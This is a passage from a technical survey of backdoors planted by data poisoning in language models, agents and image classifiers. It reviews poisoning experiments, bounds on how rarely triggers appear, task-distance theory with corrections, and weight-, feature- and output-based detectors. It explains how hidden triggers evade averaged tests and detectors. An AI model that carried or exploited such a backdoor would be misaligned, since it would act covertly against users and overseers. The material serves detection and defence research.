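The team also compared a poisoned Pythia model with the original on eight standard tests. The two models shared the first 142,000 of their 143,000 training steps. The largest difference between their scores was 1 percentage point, on a logic test. The team's own measurement of the original's score on that test differed from the published score by 1.5 points.

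For a third Trojan, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. One such model, with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, had a clean accuracy of 100 per cent and a near-trigger accuracy of 93 per cent, so about 7 per cent of near misses set it off. Its test scores show how much the choice of clean reference can matter:

| Test | Original model | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
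|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The poisoned model is clearly worse than the original but better than the model fine-tuned on clean data. Each test had only 100 questions, so the scores are rough. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the fine-tuned models' trouble replying with just a letter.

### Theorems with a fixed poisoning ratio

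Wang and colleagues' theorems require a fixed poisoning ratio ρ, but the experiments keep the number of poisoned documents constant, so ρ shrinks like 1/n as the number of training documents n grows. If the risk on the poisoned mixture, R_mix, shrinks like n^(−1/2), the term R_mix/ρ in their bound on the triggered risk grows like √n, so 20 times as much data makes the term about 4.5 times as large. Because the experiments don't keep ρ fixed, they don't contradict the theorems.

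Manoj and Blum's theorem is closer to the experiments, because its number of poisoned examples does not depend on the amount of clean data. That number grows with the size of the network, whereas Souly and colleagues saw no such growth between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The two results are compatible, because the theorem's number is sufficient but may not be necessary.

The toy example with two weights suggests why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. Clean inputs have x₂ = 0, so training on them does not change the second weight. Suppose clean examples hold the first weight at 1, the second starts at 0, and each training step on the poisoned input (+1, 20) removes 1 per cent of the remaining error on that input. Its score starts at 1, moves towards −1, and turns negative after 69 poisoned steps, however many clean steps come in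 between.

In real networks, clean examples do have some effect. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the German Trojan slowly weakened. Training the model to answer German questions in English nearly removed the Trojan.

### Replications and limits in 2026

Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Later experiments give some support to the second concern.

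In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent (a model that carries out actions on a computer) to take a harmful extra action when the trigger was present. In 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a working Trojan, and 750 did not reliably produce one even when they made up almost half the data. So the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number required was much higher than for GPT-3.5.

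The share of poisoned examples did affect behaviour on untriggered prompts. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working Trojan misbehaved on at most 2 per cent of these prompts. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did. Training loss was a poor guide to the Trojan's success rate. In one setting, four runs ended with losses within 0.007 of each other, but their success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

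Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the initial training data and then turned the models into agents with clean further training. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, the final success rate was zero at all three model sizes.

With 50,000 documents and a rare phrase as the trigger, the results were uneven:

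| Parameters | Poisoned share of data | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the count nor the share explains these figures. However, each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs elsewhere in the study varied widely. At a fixed share of 0.1 per cent, the success rate rose with model size and reached 92.7 per cent for the largest model when the trigger was ordinary text.

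Other work does not show a consistent effect of model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concerns a shift in a model's preferences rather than a Trojan. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the shift and the larger ones kept less than 15 per cent. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a Trojan that causes misclassification worked almost perfectly on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only 2 to 15 per cent of the time on a model with 8 billion.

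Hu and colleagues' poisoned models closely resembled clean ones. Before agent training, the largest averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, against 58.3 per cent for its clean counterpart. After agent training, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples without the trigger, and the clean models never did. At a rate of 0.06 per cent, by the sample-size rule for disagreements, an inspector who knew what to look for would need about 5,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the command.

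### A trigger in one of ten million prompts

A rarer trigger would be much harder to notice. Suppose one in 10 million ordinary prompts contains the trigger. The poisoned model misbehaves completely on those prompts and matches the clean model on all others. Draw a prompt from ordinary use, let a model answer it, and write P_clean and P_pois for the resulting distributions of prompt and answer together. For any event E,

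|P_pois(E) − P_clean(E)| ≤ Pr[the prompt contains the trigger] = 10⁻⁷,

because all other prompts contribute equally to both probabilities. The total variation distance is therefore at most 10⁻⁷. Any score between 0 and 1, averaged over ordinary use, can change by no more than that. A random test set of a million prompts would have a 90 per cent chance of not containing the trigger at all.

Average divergence is hardly more sensitive. If the trigger makes the model choose uniformly at random from 200,000 tokens, the divergence on triggered prompts is at most ln(200,000), or about 12.2 per token. Averaged over ordinary prompts of similar length, the divergence is at most about 0.0000012, roughly 8,000 times smaller than the limit of 0.01.

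An average over ordinary use therefore barely reflects the Trojan. A service that answers a billion prompts a day would still receive the trigger about 100 times a day, and an attacker who knows the trigger can use it at will. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* takes the largest divergence over a set of prompts instead of the average, but this reveals the Trojan only if one of the prompts contains the trigger.

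## Tang and colleagues: the distance between the clean task and the Trojan task

Tang and colleagues compare the task a clean model learns with the task the attacker wants the poisoned model to learn. They let the attacker set how much triggered inputs count, which avoids the weakness of averages over ordinary use. They argue that the closer the two tasks are, the harder the Trojan is to detect.

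### Two tasks as two distributions

A task here is a joint distribution over inputs and outputs, and Pr(y | x) is the probability of label y given input x. The clean task is the clean distribution D.

The Trojan task changes D on triggered inputs. Let B be the region where the Trojan works, and let A(B) be the set of triggered versions of the inputs in B. The attacker gives each triggered input β times the probability of the ordinary input it came from, and attaches the labels the attacker wants. This replaces whatever probability D gave to A(B). All other inputs keep theirs, so the total becomes

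Z = 1 − Pr(A(B)) + β·Pr(B),

with both probabilities taken under D. Dividing everything by Z gives the Trojan distribution T.

In the toy example with two weights, B contains only the input (+1, 0), which has probability 0.5. Its triggered version (+1, 20) never occurs naturally. With β = 0.1, Z is 1.05:

| Input and label | Probability under D | Probability under T |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, 0), label +1 | 0.5 | 0.5/1.05 ≈ 0.476 |
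| (−1, 0), label −1 | 0.5 | 0.5/1.05 ≈ 0.476 |
| (+1, 20), label −1 | 0 | 0.05/1.05 ≈ 0.048 |

The weight β differs from the poisoning ratio ρ. With β = 0.1, training data drawn from T would have ρ = 0.048. Tang and colleagues give the poisoning rate as β/(1 + β), here 0.091, but that is the triggered share among only the examples that started in B. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, β = 0.1 meant 500 poisoned pictures, about 1 per cent of the whole training set, for a source class of 5,000.

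### The distance and its relatives

The distance between the two tasks is

d(D, T) = sup ( E_D[h(x, y)] − E_T[h(x, y)] ), over all functions h with values in [0, 1].

The difference is largest when h is 1 wherever D gives an example more probability than T does, and 0 everywhere else. The supremum is therefore the largest gap between the probabilities that D and T give to the same event. So d is the total variation distance, and Reese and colleagues call it that in their 2026 restatement.

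The total variation distance d determines how well someone who knows both distributions can tell them apart from one example. If the example is drawn from D or T with equal chance, their best guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2, or about 52 per cent in the toy example. With 62 examples from T, they have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the trigger at least once. But someone who inspects a finished model has no samples from T and doesn't know what T is. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) studies detection without knowledge of the attacker and concludes that no detector can work against every attack unless the set of possible inputs is very small.

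Tang and colleagues relate their distance to two others. The H-divergence, from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), is twice the largest gap in probability over the events that a class H of yes-or-no classifiers can pick out. If H contains every classifier, half the H-divergence is total variation again, but with a smaller class it can be less. This matters because Tang and colleagues suggest finding the best h with a neural network, which can represent only some functions and so tends to underestimate the distance.

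The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where the work of moving probability is the amount moved times the distance it moves. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) gives a similar formula for it, with the supremum taken over functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance instead of over indicator functions of events.

Tang and colleagues state that the Wasserstein distance never exceeds d, which holds only if no two points are more than 1 apart. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* gives the Wasserstein distance a range from 0 to the diameter of the space. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values between 0 and 1, that diameter is about 55. If one distribution always produces an all-black picture and another always produces an all-white one, their Wasserstein distance is about 55, while their total variation distance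 is 1.

The Wasserstein distance also depends on the size of the trigger, while the total variation distance does not. If the trigger adds (0, a) to the toy input (+1, 0), the Wasserstein distance between the original and the triggered input is a, but the total variation distance is 1 however small a is. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) makes the same point with two parallel lines that move closer together.

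*Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example of the opposite, a distribution that puts probability 1/n on the number n and the rest on 0. As n grows, its total variation distance from a distribution concentrated at 0 approaches 0, while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1. An attacker who uses fewer poisoned examples and a proportionally stronger trigger gets a similar effect.

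### Where the two tasks differ

The main theorem says that if Z is at least 1, the distance equals the probability that T gains over D on triggered inputs:

d(D, T) = Σ max( Pr_T(x, y) − Pr_D(x, y), 0 ), summed over x in A(B) and all labels y.

For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral. The formula holds because outside A(B), T has the probabilities of D divided by Z, so no probability there is higher under T than under D. Both distributions sum to 1, so the total increase in probability from D to T equals the total decrease, and either total is the total variation distance. In the toy example, the only increase is 0.048, at (+1, 20).

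How common triggered inputs are in ordinary use also matters. Tang and colleagues measure this by

κ = Pr(B)/Pr(A(B)),

which is large if triggered inputs are much rarer than the inputs they came from. Z is at least 1 exactly when βκ ≥ 1, that is, when the attacker makes triggered inputs at least as common as they naturally are. In the toy example κ is infinite, and the distance is just the poisoning ratio. The theory adds something new only when inputs that look triggered also turn up in ordinary use.

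To see what it adds, suppose the trigger sets x₂ to 20 and one ordinary input in a hundred is already (+1, 20), with the correct label +1. The inputs with label +1 still have total probability 0.5, so κ is 50, and Z is 1.04 for β = 0.1. If T always gives (+1, 20) the label −1, the distance is 0.05/1.04, or 0.048 as before. If T gives it that label only 60 per cent of the time, the probability gain is 0.029 on the wrong label and 0.009 on the correct label, where D already has 0.01. The distance drops to 0.038.

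Tang and colleagues capture this effect with a third quantity, S. It is the total variation distance between the two tasks when one looks only at triggered inputs. In the example, S is 1 for the certain label and 0.6 for the uncertain one. They then claim that

(β/Z − (1 − S)/κ)·Pr(B) ≤ d(D, T) ≤ (β/Z)·Pr(B).

The lower bound is wrong. For the uncertain label it is 0.044, but the distance is 0.038. The proof relies on an inequality that fails wherever D gives a triggered example a larger share than T does. With the inequality reversed, the expression on the left is an upper bound, and the distance is only guaranteed to be at least (β/Z − 1/κ)·Pr(B). The error makes little difference when κβ is large, and none when β = 1/κ, because then Z is 1 and the distance is exactly S·Pr(B)/κ. Reese and colleagues repeat the theorem with S renamed Δ.

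### Three arguments about detectors

Tang and colleagues divide the distance by Pr(B) to compare attacks that work on different regions, and call the result α. They argue that a small α protects the attacker against three types of detector. In each argument, they fix the trigger, set β = 1/κ and assume that both models are well trained, so that their outputs approximate the conditional probabilities of their tasks. Under these conditions, α = S/κ.

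Some detectors look for inputs on which a poisoned model's outputs differ from a clean model's. For these, Tang and colleagues show that the average probability of the target label on triggered inputs is higher in the poisoned model by at most ακ. This is correct, but ακ equals S. A rare kind of trigger can have a large κ, which makes α tiny even when S is 1, and the bound then gives the attacker no protection. For S to be small, the clean and poisoned models must give nearly the same probabilities on triggered inputs even though their labels differ, so both must be almost undecided, for example with probabilities of 49 and 51 per cent for the target.

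A user could respond by ignoring uncertain answers, but Tang and colleagues object that this lowers accuracy. When they kept only MNIST predictions with a confidence above 0.8 and counted the rest as "unknown", a clean model's accuracy fell from 99.35 to 98.61 per cent. They expect larger losses on harder tasks. Some users might still accept the loss, because an answer of "unknown" is often less harmful than a wrong one.

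Other detectors examine a model's weights. The argument for these assumes that the network is approximately linear in its weights, so a change in output is the change in weights multiplied by φ(x), the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The weights must therefore change by at least the required change in output divided by the size of φ. In the toy example, the score on (+1, 20) must change from 1 to −1, and φ(x) is the input itself, with length about 20. The weights must move by at least about 0.1, which is also the actual distance between the poisoned and clean models.

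So the distance between weights is at least some multiple of ακ. This lower bound can show that a Trojan with a large S must measurably change the weights, but not that a small distance between tasks keeps the weights close, because they may differ for other reasons. Tang and colleagues conclude, more carefully, that an attacker who wants close weights should choose a small distance between tasks, which is necessary but not sufficient.

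The last argument concerns detectors that compare the internal representations of inputs. Tang and colleagues model these representations as normally distributed with the same covariance in both networks. They use Hotelling's T² statistic, which measures how clearly two sample means differ, and claim that T² is at most a constant times α², where the constant grows with the number of samples.

Their proof applies the inequality between Wasserstein distance and total variation to normal distributions, but the inequality requires a finite diameter, which normal distributions don't have. For example, two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1 apart have a Wasserstein distance of 1 but a total variation distance of only 0.38. This part of the proof can be repaired, because for normal distributions with equal covariance, a small total variation distance implies that the means are close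 relative to the spread, with a different constant.

A more serious difficulty is that the representations come from two different networks. If one network processed data from both tasks, its representations could not be further apart in total variation than the data. But two networks can represent the same data quite differently, even if both are clean. The argument does not connect the means of their representations to the distance between the tasks.

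The condition β = 1/κ also describes attacks that would hardly work. Tang and colleagues estimate κ at about 400 for BadNets on CIFAR-10, so the condition allows roughly 13 poisoned pictures for a class of 5,000. Even with 25, the attack succeeded only 39 per cent of the time. For an attack that mixes two pictures into one, they estimate κ at about 60 million, so the condition allows far less than one poisoned picture.

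### The measured correlation

The experiments used β = 0.1 throughout, so they test the general claim and not the three arguments. Tang and colleagues trained 200 clean models on each of four image datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB traffic signs, ImageNet and VGGFace2 faces), and 200 poisoned models for each of six attacks. They ran six detectors on all of the models. They define detectability as 2·|acc − 0.5|, where acc is the accuracy of the best detector, so guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1.

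These are the ranges over the four datasets:

| Attack | Detectability | Distance, as α/β |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.96–1.00 | 0.92–0.98 |
| SIG (faint waves as the trigger) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Composite (two pictures mixed) | 0.96–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Input-aware (a different trigger for each picture) | 0.97–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Wasserstein (internal features close to clean ones) | 0.69–0.72 | 0.61–0.67 |
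| Tang and colleagues' own, designed for a small distance | 0.18–0.30 | 0.35–0.41 |

The correlation over all 24 pairs was 0.978, and the two numbers differed by 0.045 on average. In a second experiment on CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues varied the distance of their own attack in nine steps, ran the two detectors that had done best against it, and found a correlation of 0.980.

The evidence for the first correlation is weaker than it seems. Four of the six attacks score close to 1 on both scales, so the 24 pairs form three clusters. The result also depends on one detector, MNTD, which searches for inputs on which clean and poisoned models differ most. Without it, the best detection accuracy against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 would have been 80 per cent, giving the attack a detectability of 0.61 at a distance of 1.00. Detectability in this sense depends on the detectors available in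 2022 as much as on the Trojan.

The second experiment is better evidence for a trend because it covers many distances. But Tang and colleagues attribute detectability below the distance to a lack of good detectors, and detectability above it to imprecise estimates of the distance. These explanations cover deviations in either direction, so it is hard to say what deviation would count against the claim.

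The theory also gives no reason to expect the two scales to be nearly equal. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, α/β is 0.98, but β and Pr(B) are both about 0.1, and multiplying all three gives an actual distance of roughly 0.01. The rule for a single example would limit accuracy to 50.5 per cent at that distance, but it doesn't apply to the detectors, which examine whole models and recognised these every time.

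Some of the reported distances are also too small to be right. The distance can't be less than the difference between the triggered shares of T and D, so

α/β ≥ 1/Z − 1/(κβ).

On CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues estimate κ at about 22 for their own attack and 55 for the Wasserstein attack. The distances α/β must then be at least about 0.53 and 0.81, but they report 0.37 and 0.67, so either the distances or the estimates of κ must be wrong. Correcting the error might not change the order of the attacks. But if the estimates of κ are right, the distance for their own attack is at least 0.53, which is no longer close to its detectability of 0.27.

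Estimates of κ could easily be wrong, because they require the probability that a given picture occurs in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues used an image generator that turns random vectors into pictures. They searched for the vector that reproduces each picture and used that vector's probability in place of the picture's. The generator may map many vectors to similar pictures or a few vectors to very different ones, and the method doesn't correct for this. The generator may also be unable to reproduce a picture with an artificial trigger.

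### When a model does not match its task

Even an exact distance between tasks would describe a trained model only if the model had learned its task. In the toy example, least squares gives the weights (1, −0.1) for any poisoning ratio above zero. Ratios of β = 0.1 and β = 0.001 therefore produce the same model, although the corresponding tasks lie at distances of 0.048 and 0.0005 from the clean one. A detector that sees only the finished model is equally likely to catch either attack.

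An honest training run can also produce this model, and the distance is then 0 because the run's task is the clean task. If poisoned training stops early, the model may not have a working Trojan, but the distance between the tasks is still 0.048. If the attacker edits the weights directly, there is no poisoned training distribution to determine β.

Real networks show the same problem when β is small. On CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded 99.97 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, but only 39 per cent at β = 0.005. The Wasserstein attack fell from 83 to 8 per cent. The Trojan task still assigns the target label to inputs with the trigger, so the trained models no longer approximated it. Reducing β brings the tasks closer, but partly by producing models that have only a weak Trojan.

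The clean task, too, leaves Pr(y | x) undetermined for inputs that never occur under D. For these inputs, Tang and colleagues use the output of a trained clean model. Clean runs of the toy model can give different outputs for (+1, 20), so the comparison depends on which run is used.

Reese and colleagues try to bring the theory closer to trained models. They replace A(B) with the set of all inputs on which the poisoned model and benign models give different outputs. This set includes triggered inputs and what they call side-effect inputs, which are ordinary inputs on which the poisoned model has changed by accident. Slightly altered triggers that still work enlarge the region B. Reese and colleagues write that the same theorem then holds for the larger set.

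The change makes the distance depend on what the poisoned model does, but also on the clean models in the comparison. If a model from a second clean training run replaces the poisoned one, every ordinary input on which the two clean models disagree counts as a side effect, so a model without a Trojan can be at a positive distance from the clean task.

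## Distances measured on trained models: weights, features and outputs

Tang and colleagues' distance compares tasks, so it does not measure how two trained networks differ. An inspector who has both networks can directly compare their weights, internal features or outputs.

Suppose the two networks share an architecture and have weights θ₁ and θ₂. The simplest weight distance is the length of the difference,

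d_weight = ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ = √( Σ (θ₁ⱼ − θ₂ⱼ)² ), summed over all weights j.

The other two distances need a chosen set of n inputs. Let f(x) be a network's output on x, and let h(x) be the list of values that its hidden units (the units between input and output) take on x. Then

d_feature = (1/n) · Σ ‖h₁(x) − h₂(x)‖,

d_output = (1/n) · Σ δ( f₁(x), f₂(x) ),

where both sums run over the chosen inputs and δ is some distance between two outputs. If δ is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they agree, and the inputs come from the clean distribution, d_output estimates the disagreement rate.

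### The same function with different weights

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes a network's list of weights but not the function it computes.

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and outputs the first minus the second, which always equals x. Its incoming and outgoing weights are both (1, −1). Swapping the hidden units changes both to (−1, 1). Every weight changes sign, so the weight distance is 4, the largest possible between two weight vectors of length 2. The feature distance is also nonzero, because on x = 1 the hidden values change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Only the output distance is zero, whatever inputs we choose. The units in a layer of 100 can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways without changing the network's output.

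The toy example with two weights shows the opposite problem, since a weight change of only 0.1 plants the Trojan without altering any clean output. The distance also doesn't show which weights changed. Altering each of a million weights by 0.001 gives the same distance as altering a single weight by 1.

One remedy for the ordering problem is to sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that does this and then fits a linear classifier to the weights of known clean and poisoned models. On networks trained from random initial weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for MNIST digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs.

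Sorting also discards information about which weight did what. The toy weights (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1) are identical once sorted, but the first model labels every clean input correctly and the second labels every one wrongly. On models from TrojAI's round 11, which mostly started from pre-trained networks, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. (Another table in the same chapter gives 0.99 for that round with and without sorting, so the loss is less certain than the gain.) A likely reason for the loss is that fine-tuned models keep the source model's order of hidden units, so their weights can already be compared by position.

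### How far honest training drifts

TrojAI's models trained from scratch differed much more in their weights than its fine-tuned ones. Reese and colleagues suggest this is because separate runs end in different basins of the loss (regions of weight space around different low points), whereas repeated fine-tuning of one source model probably stays in the same basin. They found Trojans much easier to detect in fine-tuned models, because a detector could check the difference from the source for odd behaviour.

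Which models count as near therefore depends largely on the choice of clean reference. Suppose two clean training runs from scratch produce models 50 units apart, and an attacker then fine-tunes one of them, moving it by 1 unit. The poisoned model is fifty times closer to the model it started from than the other clean model is. But its distance from the other clean model barely changes. If the move is perpendicular to the line between the two clean models, that distance grows only from 50 to √(50² + 1²), or about 50.01.

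Subtracting a reference model's weights before classification raised the linear detector's ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round, but made no difference in two reinforcement-learning rounds. In another object-detection round, the detector scored 0.52 even with the subtraction, which is close to guessing. The best competing method reached 0.93 in that round, so the Trojans were detectable.

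### Comparing how hidden units vary together

A feature distance can avoid the ordering problem if it ignores which unit is which. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) do this in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* by running a set of inputs through a network and computing the correlation ρᵢⱼ between every pair of units i and j. They use 1 − ρᵢⱼ as the distance between the two units, so units whose activations rise and fall together are close.

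Next, they join all pairs of units that are closer than some threshold. As they raise the threshold, loops of joined units appear and later fill in. The persistence diagram lists the thresholds at which each loop appears and disappears, and renumbering the units does not change it. To compare two networks, one pairs up their loops as closely as possible, matching any leftover loop with an imaginary one that vanishes as soon as it appears. The bottleneck distance is the largest difference in thresholds that remains within any pair.

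Zheng and colleagues prove that, for a simple synthetic dataset, there are a clean and a Trojaned network with eight hidden units each whose diagrams are at least 0.9 apart, where the maximum distance under the usual definition is 1. (Their printed definition flips the labels of the clean inputs instead of the triggered ones, apparently by mistake.) The theorem shows only that such a pair exists, not that every Trojaned network is far from every clean one or that two clean networks are close. Its inputs also include triggered ones, which an inspector would rarely have.

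### Outputs compared with a pool of clean models

Output distances avoid the ordering problem, but clean training runs still produce models with different outputs. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a suspect model with a pool of clean ones. In its scenario, a consumer-protection authority poses as a customer and asks a firm to train a classifier on given data with a given recipe. The authority can follow the same recipe and vary only the random seeds, so its pool shows how much clean models differ.

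In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a kind of picture that ordinary data do not contain, rather than a mark added to an ordinary picture. For example, the attacker might add pictures of fruit and vegetables to the training data for "horse". Berta and colleagues poisoned one class per model this way, using CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They excluded the kind of picture that a clean model was already most likely to put in the attacked class, since it came closest to being a natural Trojan. The poisoned models were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary pictures.

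The score of a model θ is its median distance from the clean models in the pool:

s(θ) = median of d(θ, θᵢ), over all clean models θᵢ other than θ itself.

The authority calls a model clean if s(θ) is at most some threshold ν. To set ν, it also trains poisoned models and maximises

J = (share of poisoned models caught) + (share of clean models passed) − 1.

J is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, the accuracy is (J + 1)/2. Each pool had 14 clean and 14 poisoned models, and Berta and colleagues tested each model with a threshold set on the other 27.

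They tried five distances between the outputs on a single input: cross-entropy, Kullback–Leibler divergence, the cosine distance between the probabilities, the cosine distance between the logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities), and whether the labels differ. The logit distance proved the most reliable. For logit vectors z₁ and z₂, it is

1 − (z₁ · z₂)/(‖z₁‖‖z₂‖),

which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction, even if one model is more confident than the other.

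They tried the average, median, maximum and standard deviation of these values over all test inputs as the distance between models, and settled on the standard deviation. It is large when two models nearly agree on most inputs and differ sharply on a few, which may be why it suits a Trojan in one class out of ten. It isn't a distance in the usual sense, because two models that differ by the same amount on every input have a distance of 0.

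The test inputs came from five sources: the training pictures, the ordinary test pictures, adversarial versions of the test pictures, random noise, and "inverted" pictures. To make an inverted picture, Berta and colleagues searched for an input that the suspect model confidently assigned to a class even though the input's internal features were unlike those of a real example. This search produced fruit-like pictures for the model with fruit hidden in its "horse" class.

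These are the resulting accuracies:

| Test inputs | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 93% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Adversarial pictures | 93% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Inverted pictures | 93% | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| Training pictures | 89% | 96% | 86% | 82% |
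| Random noise | 89% | 82% | 75% | 64% |

The first row is the most relevant to closeness. Clean accuracy could not separate the poisoned models from the clean ones, but a finer comparison of outputs on the same kind of clean picture separated nearly all of them. Even on clean inputs, then, whether the poisoned models counted as close to the clean ones depended on the measure.

The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Berta and colleagues chose the logit distance and the standard deviation after trying 100 combinations on these same pools. With only 28 models, a perfect score could occur with a true accuracy of about 90 per cent. The best inputs also varied between datasets. On a face dataset, accuracy was 86 per cent with the training pictures and 54 per cent, barely better than guessing, with the inverted pictures.

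The ranking changed when the simulated firm tried to hide the Trojan. Berta and colleagues tested 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, and 15 of the poisoned ones came from a firm that knew the detection method and tried to evade it. With a large pool of 180 models for calibration, detection was 86 per cent accurate using the inverted pictures and 74 per cent accurate using the ordinary test pictures. In theory, a game between an attacker who adjusts a model and an inspector who tries to recognise its outputs can reach an equilibrium where the poisoned and clean output distributions are identical, provided that both sides have unlimited capacity and optimise perfectly. Berta and colleagues say that a better evasion might exist, and their results do not establish what every efficient test could achieve, which is a question for cryptography.

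A large distance from the pool does not prove that a model has a Trojan either, because the score measures any departure from the training recipe. The method could also flag a model from a firm that saved money by training for fewer rounds than agreed. The score cannot be computed for a model trained on private data, because the authority cannot then train a clean pool.

### Ten attacks measured in three spaces

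Few attacks are designed to be inconspicuous in every respect. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured ten attacks on image classifiers in three ways. The input measures show how much the trigger changes a picture. The feature measures show how well triggered and clean pictures separate inside the network. The weight measures show whether a few channels (groups of hidden units that apply the same filter across a picture) are unusually sensitive or respond strongly to the trigger.

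The main comparison used ResNet18 networks on four datasets. Nine of the attacks ran at two poisoning ratios on each dataset, and the tenth edits the model directly, which makes 76 models in all. Tajalli and colleagues ranked these models within each dataset and averaged the ranks into a "footprint" between 0, the smallest, and 1, the largest:

| Attack | Inputs | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
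| BppAttack (coarser colours) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA (direct change to the model) | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet (warped picture) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets (small patch) | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond (optimised, correct labels) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend (faint second picture) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
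| DFST (changed style) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus (optimised, correct labels) | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Of the attacks compared, BppAttack has the smallest footprint in input space, Adaptive Patch in feature space and Grond in weight space. Tajalli and colleagues conclude that attacks with a small footprint in one space usually have a larger one in another.

The table supports this trade-off mainly between inputs and weights. When the ten attacks are ranked by these averages, the correlation is about −0.75 between the input and weight columns, but about +0.7 between features and weights. So attacks seem to trade a less visible trigger for larger changes inside the network. Grond is a partial exception, with a medium input footprint and small ones elsewhere, and DFST has large footprints in both inputs and features.

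The correlations between individual measures are weaker. Over all 76 models, the average correlation between an input measure and a weight measure was −0.24, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.41 to 0.07, so there may be no relation. There is stronger evidence that the spaces differ, because measures within one space agreed more than measures from different spaces, by 0.50 on average, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62.

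Some of the attacks with small footprints hardly worked, and a Trojan that the network has barely learned leaves little to measure. With 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Adaptive Patch succeeded only 30 per cent of the time. Only 2 of its 8 models reached a success rate of 60 per cent. But when Tajalli and colleagues excluded the models below that rate, the same three attacks still had the smallest footprints.

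They also trained 14 more models for each of Adaptive Patch and Grond, using one successful setting per attack. Most of these models worked well. On two measures for each attack, all of them had smaller footprints than any of the 28 models from four other attacks, but on a third measure the ranges overlapped.

Different measures of the same space can also rank attacks differently. DFBA changes one channel per layer. On CIFAR-10, the largest response of any channel to its trigger was 413, against at most about 14 for the other attacks. But DFBA looked less conspicuous than BadNets on a measure that averages over channels, scoring 10.2 against at least 16.

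That averaged measure, called TUP, is the only one in the study that uses a clean model as a reference. For each channel, it takes the ratio

R = E‖a_p(A(x)) − a_p(x)‖ / E‖a_c(A(x)) − a_c(x)‖,

where a_p and a_c are the channel's activations in the poisoned and clean networks, and multiplies R by a bound on how strongly the channel can amplify its input. A ratio of 1 means that the trigger affects the channel equally in both networks. But this pairs each channel with the one in the same position in the clean network, and the two need not do the same job, because the order of channels is as arbitrary as the order of hidden units.

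The other measures describe a single picture or a single network, so a small footprint does not necessarily mean the poisoned network is close to a clean one. Tajalli and colleagues treat 0 as the ideal bound on amplification. The clean CIFAR-10 network scored 6.09, BadNets 6.59 and Grond 3.60 with 5 per cent of the data poisoned. Grond therefore has a smaller footprint than BadNets, even though its score is much further from the clean network's.

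## Goldwasser and colleagues: models that no efficient test can tell apart

TrojAI's detectors and the distances between trained networks each rely on particular signs of a Trojan, which an attacker who knows them may be able to avoid. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead define closeness between two distributions over models, one produced by an honest trainer and one by an attacker. The distributions are close, and the Trojan is undetectable, if no test that runs in a reasonable time can do noticeably better than chance at identifying which distribution a model came from.

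### The distinguishing game

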